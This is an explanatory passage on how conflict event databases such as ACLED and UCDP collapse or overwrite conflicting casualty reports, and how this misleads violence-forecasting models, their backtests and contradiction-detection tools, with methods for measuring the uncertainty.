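Forecasters use event data to predict where violence will spread. If the data give a single death toll of 7 for a strike and omit the 12 and 30 that other sources reported, a model trained on them treats the 7 as a measurement. If the model then predicts 12 deaths for a similar strike and the database records 7, the forecaster will count the prediction as an error, even if 12 people died.

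Rules for choosing a figure can also create false patterns. Suppose every source is equally likely to report 7, 12 or 30 deaths, and a database always keeps the lowest figure. The average recorded toll will be 16.3 for events with one source, 11.2 for events with two independent sources, and 9.1 for events with three. A model trained on these records would predict that attacks are less deadly in places with more journalists, although the violence is the same everywhere. More data of the same kind would only reinforce this error, because the pattern does exist in the records.

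*Systematic measurement error in election violence data* found errors of this general type when it compared standard event datasets with surveys of local election monitors. The datasets missed events throughout the election cycle, especially in densely populated areas and places where people expected violence. These omissions produced statistically significant relationships where none existed. The errors came from missing events rather than deleted disagreements, but in both cases the gaps followed a pattern that an analyst could mistake for a cause.

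Keeping the original reports lets researchers correct some of these errors. In a 2019 paper, the political scientists Scott Cook and Nils Weidmann argued that merging several reports into one record discards differences that researchers need to estimate and correct reporting errors. According to PoliSciData, they tested this with simulations and with the protest database for which Weidmann had helped build a news filter, and found that using the separate reports made the analysis significantly more precise.

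Corrections that overwrite earlier records can also make tests of forecasting models misleading. If a forecaster builds a model today and tests it on the war in Ukraine in 2023, the data will include many deaths that ACLED added only in June 2025. Nobody using ACLED had that information in 2023, so the test may make the model look better than it would have been. A fair test needs a copy of the data as it stood in 2023. The forecaster also needs to know when sources were added or lost. In November 2023, ACLED lost a source that had contributed to about a quarter of its events in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and from June 2025 a new local network in Somalia raised the number of events recorded there each week by about 50%. A model that uses only event counts could treat the first change as a lull and the second as an escalation.

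The same loss affects the software that flags contradictions. If a team trains its next detector on past cases and the archive contains only the final figure for Orlesh, the event will look undisputed despite the reports of 7, 12 and 30 deaths. The detector may then learn to ignore the kind of contradiction it should flag.

A forecaster who has the full range can at least measure how much the dispute matters, for example by training the model many times, each time drawing one plausible toll for every disputed event, and seeing how far the forecasts move. The draws should reflect how likely each toll is, which low and high figures alone do not show. Vesco and colleagues surveyed UCDP's coders and used the answers to estimate a distribution of plausible deaths for each recorded death toll and type of violence. They also published software that can apply this method to future UCDP releases.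 They consider the distributions more realistic than UCDP's own low and high estimates, and the distributions correct for UCDP's tendency to undercount. The method still relies on the coders' judgement of how wrong the reports are, so it cannot replace the conflicting reports themselves.
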